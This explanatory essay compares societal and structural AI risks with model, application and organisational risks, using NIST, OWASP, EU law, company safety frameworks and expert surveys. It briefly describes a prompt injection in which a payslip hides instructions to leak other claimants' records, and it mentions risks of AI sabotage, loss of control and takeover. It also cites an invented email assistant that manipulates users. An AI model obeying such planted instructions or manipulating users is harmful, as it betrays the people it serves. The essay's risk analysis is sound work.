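# Societal risks from advanced AI: how they differ from model, application and organisational risks

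## Four levels at which AI risk is assessed

Societal risks from advanced AI are risks to the systems that a whole population depends on, such as its economy, its state and its public debate. Most AI safety work is narrower in scope. Developers test one model before release, security teams probe one product, and auditors check how one company or agency runs its controls. These checks are useful, but a society could still be worse off from the combined effect of AI uses that each passed.

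NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, sorts risks by scope in its volume on generative AI. It places them at the level of an individual model or system, an application built for a specific use, or the "ecosystem", meaning anything beyond a single system or organisation. NIST wrote the guide for organisations to use, so it has no separate level for the organisation itself. The organisation should have one, because it can fail in ways that neither its model nor its product does. Adding it makes four levels, which can be distinguished by asking four questions.

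| Level | What do assessors examine? | What counts as failure? | Who can fix it? | When does harm appear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | What one AI model can do or tends to do | Wrong, biased or dangerous outputs | The developer | Usually as soon as someone acts on the output |
| Application | One product or deployment, with its data, tools and users | Leaked data, manipulated inputs, unsafe actions | The firm that builds or runs the product | Minutes to weeks |
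| Organisational | One company's or agency's policies, roles, audits and controls | Errors that nobody catches or corrects | Its managers, auditors or supervising authority | Months to years |
| Societal | Systems that a whole population depends on | Loss of something many people need, even if every organisation meets its own standard | Legislatures, regulators, or many organisations acting together | Often years, sometimes all at once |

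The last column is a rule of thumb. NIST says only that harm may occur abruptly or over a long period, and gives disinformation's slow effect on trust in public institutions as an example of the latter.

### One benefits office at four levels

In a hypothetical benefits office, AI reads claims and drafts decisions, which officials then sign. The model mistakes a claimant's monthly pay for weekly pay, and the draft refuses her claim because she appears to earn about four times her actual income. This is a model-level failure, and testers can find it by running the model on a few thousand forms with known answers and counting the errors. The developer can then retrain the model. The testers still need to know something about the office, because results on clean sample forms reveal little about how the model will handle bad scans and crossed-out handwriting. *The science and practice of proportionality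 in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, argues more generally that an evaluation has to reflect the conditions of deployment and follow the pathway from the model to the harm.

Even after the developer fixes the misreading, another claimant could upload a payslip with hidden instructions to attach other people's records to the reply, and the model could follow them. No accuracy test on forms would catch this. The weakness is in the application, which lets text in an untrusted document affect which records the model takes from the case database. The firm that built the application can fix it.

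Suppose that repair works too. The model still gets one form in a hundred wrong, and the office has no appeals process. At 20,000 claims a year, the office makes 200 wrong decisions and may never learn of any of them, in which case its records will show an error rate of zero. Only the office's managers, or whoever supervises them, can fix this.

An appeals desk would help, but having a procedure doesn't guarantee that it works. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. The paper derives this pattern from three earlier technological disasters and applies it to AI developers, so its case about AI relies heavily on analogy.

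Suppose the office does everything well, and most other offices and claimants adopt similar tools. A claim that used to take an evening now takes two minutes, so people file more claims, attach longer documents and contest more refusals. The offices cope by relying more on their tools. As officials who learned the work by deciding cases retire, their successors learn it by reviewing drafts. After ten or fifteen years, few officials can judge a difficult case unaided, even at the appeals desk.

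Each office has an accurate model, a secure application and a working procedure, but the country has lost the ability to check whether its benefits system decides correctly. No office can restore that ability alone, because one that went back to reading claims by hand would face the same large volume of claims while each official decided far fewer of them. A legislature could change what a claim requires, or pay for a reserve of officials who keep deciding cases without AI.

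If the offices also share one model, they make the same mistakes, so a claimant whom one office wrongly refuses will probably be refused by the next. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model, which exposes them all to the same failure. Sharing a model is also the quickest way for societal harm to arise in this example, because one bad update could affect every office on the same morning.

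Assessing this level means studying the country as well as the software. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt, and sketches how they might apply to Australia. For the benefits system, these might include how many households live on the payments, how many trained officials could step in during a failure, and how fast the rules could change. The framework is a prototype meant to close what it calls the "context gap" in AI evaluation, which arises because risk assessments rely heavily on tests of the model and include little about the place where people will use it.

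### The structural perspective

The usual vocabulary of AI risk divides harms into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do damage, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. These categories do little to explain how careful offices end up with a result that none of them wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Remedies then focus on that step too, by punishing the culprit, restricting the obviously dangerous tool or writing ethical guidelines for engineers. The chain is often much longer, and people could intervene at many earlier points.

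Their alternative starts by asking whether the harm would become much less likely if one agent behaved better. If it would, for example because a criminal lost access or an engineer took more care, then misuse or accident describes the case well enough. In many situations, they argue, the risk would stay roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Such risk is structural, meaning that a technology has changed the incentives and environment in which people act, and harm can follow even if nobody misuses anything and nothing malfunctions.

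Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI systems safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper excludes these risks from the plan on the grounds that an AI developer can do little about them, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution.

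The result of the counterfactual test depends on who counts as an agent. A parliament is in a sense one agent, and a single law might well solve the problem of the benefits offices. A risk meets the test if no participant in the situation can remove it, even if someone outside could. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same point. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority has the standing to do this between countries.

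Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways before the First World War as a historical example of a structural cause. The trains ran as their designers intended, but on one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how a structural cause could work but does not prove that one did in 1914.

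The influence can run in two directions. In one, AI alters the structure in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the state being tracked would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

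Existing structures also influence the decisions people make about AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber test car that, under automated control, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Drawing on early press reports, Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They wrote that the engineers did this because an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and because the team wanted to impress a new chief executive who might close the project.

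The official investigation, published nine months after their essay, suggests that the commentators who blamed the software were partly right. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US transport accident investigator, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber said it had built in this delay because of false alarms. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking.

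The longer causal chain still holds after the correction, and the evidence for it is stronger. NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 the unit had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The board's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). NTSB sent its recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle licensing authorities and Uber.

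Replacing the operator would probably have left the next crash about as likely as before. Investigators described long distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, even though it rarely checked the videos. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Better behaviour by one person might therefore have been enough that night, but the test concerns the level of risk over many nights.

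### What "structural" can and cannot sort

The Uber case also shows why "structural" is a poor label for a class of events. The crash involved a careless operator, flawed software and commercial pressure, so it would be odd to file it under only one of them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, concludes that structure is primarily a perspective, which anyone can also apply to accidents and misuse. In a later comment, a co-author called the division into accident, misuse and structural risks mostly an unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that their risk areas overlap.

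Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". If the perspective view is right, that share has no clear meaning, because anyone who looks for structural causes will find them in any risk.

The idea is still useful in practice despite this objection. For a particular risk, one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with better engineering or tighter access. Changing incentives would hardly reduce the risk of a misread form, but it would remove most of the risk that skills decline across all benefits offices. Some cases also still involve no malicious or incompetent actor, such as the nuclear example or markets that move toward monopoly because AI favours large firms.

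Another worry is that calling a risk "structural" excuses the people responsible. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, raised this in the comments on Krueger's post. He argued that "accident" invites people to ask why Boeing did not fix its 737 MAX, while "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger accepted the point but thought "accident" had a worse effect, because it leads people to expect that developers only need to be more careful and hides the incentives that push them toward less caution. The Tempe investigation named the operator, the company and the state in a single finding, which suggests that people don't have to choose between the two framings.

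### "Structural", "societal" and "systemic"

"Structural" describes how a risk arises, and "societal" describes what it harms. A risk is often both, but it can be one without the other. The Uber crash had structural causes but killed one person. An attacker who used AI to bring down a national power grid would cause societal harm through misuse, without structural causes.

"Systemic" is more ambiguous because it has both a general and a legal meaning. In general use, it refers to risk that spreads through connected systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and a footnote in NIST's guide treats "ecosystem", "societal" and "systemic" risks as one category. In this general sense, its meaning is close to that of "societal".

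The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. Its definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the text in *AI Act Documents*. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If the benefits offices all used an older, less capable model, the loss of their officials' judgement would be a societal harm with structural causes, but it would probably fall outside the Act's definition.

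## What model, application and organisational frameworks cover

Model, application and organisational frameworks follow roughly the same procedure. Someone chooses a model, a product or a company's controls to test, compares the result with a threshold, and responds if the result crosses it. The problems a framework can catch depend mostly on the choice of what to test, because a test only finds problems in what is tested.

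### Model level: company safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, in which they name a few capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm and describe what they will do when a model acquires one. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the designation meant stronger safeguards for its release.

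Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model meets one of these if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other if it could replace the few world-class specialists needed to create new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe more likely.

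The remaining threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, so with two years of progress in one, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to define in measurable terms.

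Anthropic has relaxed its response to crossing a threshold. The first version of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead published reports, every three to six months, on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

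Anthropic's thresholds do not include persuasion or job loss. Anthropic mentions power under automated research, because fast progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself could disrupt "the global balance of power". It also recommends that developers at this stage ensure that no insider, including the chief executive, can use internal models to cause catastrophic harm. This recommendation is close to a safeguard against power concentration, but it applies only when models reach the threshold for research capability. A company could come to dominate an economy by selling a good but less capable product without crossing that threshold. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns outside the policy that sets these thresholds.

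The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

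Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal. It also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found OpenAI's reasoning on persuasion entirely unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but did not think this excused the company.

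OpenAI has since begun to cover persuasion again because of legal obligations in California and the EU. To meet them, it published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", including election interference and other campaigns to undermine democratic processes. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That is plausible, since an influence operation can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. But without a tier, it is unclear what finding would lead OpenAI to hold a model back.

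The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm.

| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
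| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Three tiers | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Three tiers | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Threshold | Under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Early approach |
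| Persuasion or manipulation | None | Removed | Named, no tiers | Threshold |
| Job loss | None | None | None | None |
| Power concentration | No separate threshold | None | None | None |

The table may soon be out of date because OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI's October 2026 rules for model behaviour also name human agency as one of five values, so models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new rules. Even a model that followed them perfectly would only treat each user well. The rules set no limit on how far a population may come to depend on such models.

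OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm also fits sudden disasters better than gradual damage. It includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The word "includes" leaves room for other harms, but the example doesn't fit a case where 100,000 people lose their jobs over five years, because there would be no single incident to investigate.

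The frameworks leave much unspecified even for the risks they cover. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. They would probably miss a societal risk that develops outside those categories. The scores rate written commitments rather than what companies do, involve subjective judgement, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

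### Application level: the OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes widely used lists of the ten main risks in AI products. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection, such as a claimant hiding instructions for the model in a payslip. It also includes leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", or giving a model more permissions than its task needs. A separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, adds risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory.

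At the application level, testers examine a whole product, along with its data, tools and users. They try the attacks OWASP lists, and the builder responds by narrowing permissions, separating untrusted text from instructions, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. OWASP sets no numerical threshold, so each builder decides how much risk to accept.

Both lists have entries that concern human judgement. The language-model list covers users who trust false output, and the agent list covers agents that exploit a person's trust. A tester can check both by watching how people use one product. The agent list also includes cascading failures, in which an error spreads from one agent to others. This is the closest either list comes to systemic risk in the general sense, but it requires the agents to be connected. Two benefits offices may make the same mistake because they bought the same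 model, even if they have no connection to each other. A security test of either office would then find no error spreading between them.

### Organisational level: NIST, ISO and the White House accord

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The organisation assigns responsibility, describes where it uses AI and whom that might affect, chooses ways to measure the risks, and then decides which to treat first. NIST lists harm to democratic participation and to the global financial system among the possible consequences of AI. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

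ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, works differently because an outside auditor can certify a company against it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company must list every control in the standard and justify in writing including or excluding each one. One of these controls is to assess and document the societal impacts of the company's AI systems throughout their life. No other instrument at this level addresses society so directly. But the assessment covers only the company's own systems, and the auditor checks that the company carried it out properly. If 300 benefits offices each correctly concluded that their own effect on the national pool of skilled officials was negligible, their combined effect could still exhaust the pool.

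The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also covers a company's internal governance, including internal controls, an auditor and a board committee. These measures would have helped at Uber's self-driving unit, which had no dedicated safety manager when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. They make it harder for a company to ignore risks it already recognises, but they don't provide information about how its competitors' products are affecting the same labour market or the same voters.

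### The EU's legal category of systemic risk

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions negative effects on "society as a whole", but each of its other conditions excludes some societal harms. The risk must stem from the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products and organisations that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

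Providers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act also regulates individual uses of AI. It treats AI used to decide on public benefits as high-risk, but the EU has deferred the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. Those rules also apply to each system separately.

The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to demonstrate compliance, narrows the duties further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrates this in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it wrote for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code. The developer first reviews a broad range of possible risks, including threats to economic security and the concentration of power. It then always analyses cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful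 manipulation. It analyses others only if they seem important enough on criteria such as whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how quickly they develop and whether people could repair the damage.

A provider could therefore select power concentration and analyse it thoroughly, or consider it, give reasons for leaving it out, and stop there. A slow harm would tend to rate low on speed, even if it would be very hard to reverse. Measurement is difficult even for manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. METR gives example thresholds for the other three, such as a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. For manipulation, it leaves a placeholder for the developer to define a measurable tier.

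### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most organisations that use AI do not build frontier models, so company safety frameworks reveal little about them. Saeri and colleagues studied this wider group in a paper published in October 2026. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 they collected 539 documents from annual reports, websites and other public sources. A language model coded passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

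The percentages in the study give the share of companies that publicly acknowledged a risk, meaning that they recognised somewhere that it exists or is relevant. The percentages include companies that described no response to the risk and leave out companies that manage it carefully but never mention it in public.

| Risk | Share of the top 100 acknowledging it | Estimated share of the top 1,000 |
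| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 0% | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

The 0.4% estimate for human agency is based on four companies that acknowledged the risk, all of them in the top 100 and in the information sector. None of the 100 smaller companies did. The estimate counts each of the top 100 once and each smaller company nine times, which gives four in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 3.1%. The researchers found no company that acknowledged power centralisation, and the interval for the top 1,000 goes up to 2.7%.

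Companies may leave these subjects out partly because of the purpose of their public documents. In an annual report, a company tells investors what could hurt it, and its own growing power is unlikely to hurt its shareholders. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm markets, institutions and the public, and their own results fit this pattern. They also compared companies' acknowledgements of risks with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated power centralisation among the most severe risks up to 2030. Across all the risks, they found no detectable relationship between severity and acknowledgement (correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). The severity ratings are forecasts, however, and companies could reasonably disagree with them.

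The study also omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly listed, and the researchers may have overlooked some documents. They emailed companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The study is good evidence that large companies say almost nothing in public about power or human agency, but much weaker evidence about what they do.

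### Do these frameworks miss societal risk?

The frameworks consider harm to society as well as to individuals. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and OpenAI's covers attempts to undermine democracy. NIST, ISO and the EU all mention that society or its institutions could be harmed. Some societal harms are also well suited to testing at model level. If a single model could help someone start a pandemic, evaluating that model and restricting access to it is a sensible way to protect a whole population.

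Each framework tests something that belongs to one provider or organisation, and none requires anyone to measure effects that appear only when many of them are combined. Anthropic's framework comes closest to requiring this. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little, it must compare its capabilities and protections with those of its competitors. It also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when its own additional contribution may be small.

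This kind of comparison can hide a shared harm as easily as reveal it. Suppose ten developers sell similar models that together cause officials across a country to lose their skills. If any one developer withdrew, its customers would switch to the other nine and the harm would hardly change. Each developer could truthfully report that it added almost nothing to the harm, although the ten together caused all of it. Stelling and colleagues raise the related concern that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

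One argument for a narrow framework is that a company can only be held responsible for what it controls. Anthropic doesn't decide how many officials a government trains, and unemployment depends on interest rates and tax law as well as on AI. Penalising one developer for the overall outcome would be arbitrary. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its technical safety plan. A narrow framework is also easier to enforce, and with a median score of 18%, companies still have much to do on the risks they have already agreed to address.

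In this form the reply is right about liability, but it doesn't settle what companies should measure and report. No company controls the climate, yet many report their emissions, including indirect ones from what they buy and sell. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after the United Kingdom made listed companies put emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. AI has no agreed equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a developer could report how many public agencies use its model, and an agency could report how often its officials change an AI draft before signing it. A national body, such as a regulator or a statistics office, would then have to add up the figures. The difficulty of defining a measure is not a decisive objection, since Anthropic keeps a threshold for automated research even though it has had to rewrite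 it twice in a year.

Companies also make choices that reduce one risk but increase another. Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted users makes misuse less likely, but it gives those users an advantage over everyone else. In a footnote to its example framework, METR suggests that letting outside users use a model's AI research abilities, even extensively, may help counter the concentration of power. A developer that considers only misuse would see such access only as a risk.

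## Which effects count as societal risks

People disagree about which risks from AI count as "societal". Some define them by the size of the outcome, so a risk is societal if it could damage something a whole population depends on, whatever causes it. This definition includes the slow loss of skilled officials. It also includes an engineered pandemic and a takeover by one AI system, even if the pandemic or takeover starts with a lone criminal or a single flawed model. Others define societal risks by their cause and include only harms that arise from widespread use and changed incentives. Under this definition, the loss of skilled officials still counts, but the pandemic and the takeover don't.

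The definition affects how well existing safety work appears to cover societal risks. Company safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks that could harm millions of people, so they are already largely about societal risk if it is defined by outcome, but they barely cover it if it is defined by cause.

The outcome reading keeps "societal" separate from "structural", while the cause reading counts only those societal risks that are also structural.

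### How published lists draw the line

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) selects harms by outcome and then sorts them by cause. It counts a harm as "societal-scale" if it affects an entire society, or if it affects individuals or groups and is widespread enough. The sorting uses fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. This method starts from the failure to be avoided and divides its possible causes until every possibility is covered. *TASRA* divides them by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

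For one type of risk in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, no single institution is mainly responsible. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

In one fictional example, employers use a free algorithm to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look right. In a longer story, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for their basic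 needs.

The other five branches have an identifiable creator, and they differ in what the creator intended or foresaw:

- **The impact is bigger than expected.** A chatbot that advises people about stress does well in a six-month trial, which did not recruit whole groups of friends. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties use it. It tells entire groups of friends to get some distance from their stressors, and they leave their jobs or colleges together.
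- **The impact is worse than expected.** An email assistant learns that users send more of its drafts when it makes them nervous about the recipient. Over several years, many of them become distrustful of other people.
- **The creator is indifferent.** Staff suspect that a profitable product harms its users, but the company carries on. An outside audit finds nothing because nobody can interpret the system.
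- **Criminals use the technology as a weapon**, for example by loading explosives onto a delivery drone.
- **States use it as a weapon**, up to mass killing by drones.

An engineered pandemic and the production web therefore belong on the same tree but call for different remedies. Critch and Russell suggest using technical protection to make software hard for criminals to modify. Where responsibility is diffuse, they want an institution that can monitor how algorithms interact across the whole economy, because the problem may not be noticeable from any single company's position.

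The branches are not always separate in practice. A harm that a company did not foresee becomes a case of indifference once its staff notice it and do nothing. Most of the examples are invented, so they show how each kind of harm could happen but not how likely it is.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reviews the academic literature and sorts risks by what they damage. Its researchers started with 1,781 documents, removed duplicates, screened the remaining 1,452 and kept 86. The 13 categories they drew from these include democracy, the economy, power and irreversible social change, but also warfare, rogue AI systems, and harm to animals or to AI capable of suffering.

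The list is broad partly because the researchers searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as well as "societal harm", so they were bound to find sudden catastrophes. Yet they conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a single event, a description that fits declining trust in institutions much better than an engineered pathogen. They based this first version of the list on a rapid reading and did not judge whether any risk was plausible, so the 13 categories are a guide to what academics discuss.

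The review is most useful for separating risks from their sources, of which it lists 50. These sources include algorithmic monoculture and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Neither is a harm in itself. For example, a hundred offices can share a model for years without harm if the model makes no serious mistake.

The list of societal risks in Risk-First, a framework for managing risk in software development, mixes hazards with their possible consequences. It includes emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that a system's developers did not design. Emergent behaviour is a property of a model or of several interacting systems, and testers can look for it. Whether it harms a society depends on where people use the system and how much they rely on it. Listing hazards and consequences together makes it hard to tell whether to test the model or study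 the society where people use it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has no societal category. Its compilers merged 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains with 24 subdomains, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. One domain covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, including power centralisation, unemployment, competitive races and weak governance, but other domains also contain societal risks. The repository puts loss of human agency under human–computer interaction, loss of a shared sense of reality under misinformation, and risks from many interacting AI systems under technical safety. This arrangement suits a database, in which each risk needs one place, but it hides how often the same widespread use of AI underlies several risks.

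In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, identifies civilisation-scale risks by the capability of the AI involved. His concern at that scale is what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His five categories of risk are autonomy (AI systems acting on goals of their own), misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects.

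Amodei's list therefore covers the pandemic, the takeover and mass job loss. It would leave out a biased hiring tool that every large employer uses, because such a tool doesn't need anything close to powerful AI. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk would leave it out too.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the repository's 24 subdomains for a Delphi study, a survey repeated over several rounds so that experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

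For each risk in a field they knew, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that both would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or irreversible authoritarian rule worldwide. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for addressing it. Finally, all of them chose up to three top concerns from the full list of risks.

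| Most severe risks if current practices continue | Mean severity (out of 5) | Mean estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

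Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, but only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the exact order means little. It ranked second among the experts' top concerns, with 23.5% choosing it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. But the definition the experts saw combined the concentration of power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so someone worried only about inequality could have rated it as highly as someone worried about a coup.

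Pragmatic measures lowered the estimates for every risk, but five stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe. Model testing usually focuses on two of these: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts attributed much of this persistence to causes such as economies of scale in computing and feedback between commercial and political power, and safeguards inside a model address neither.

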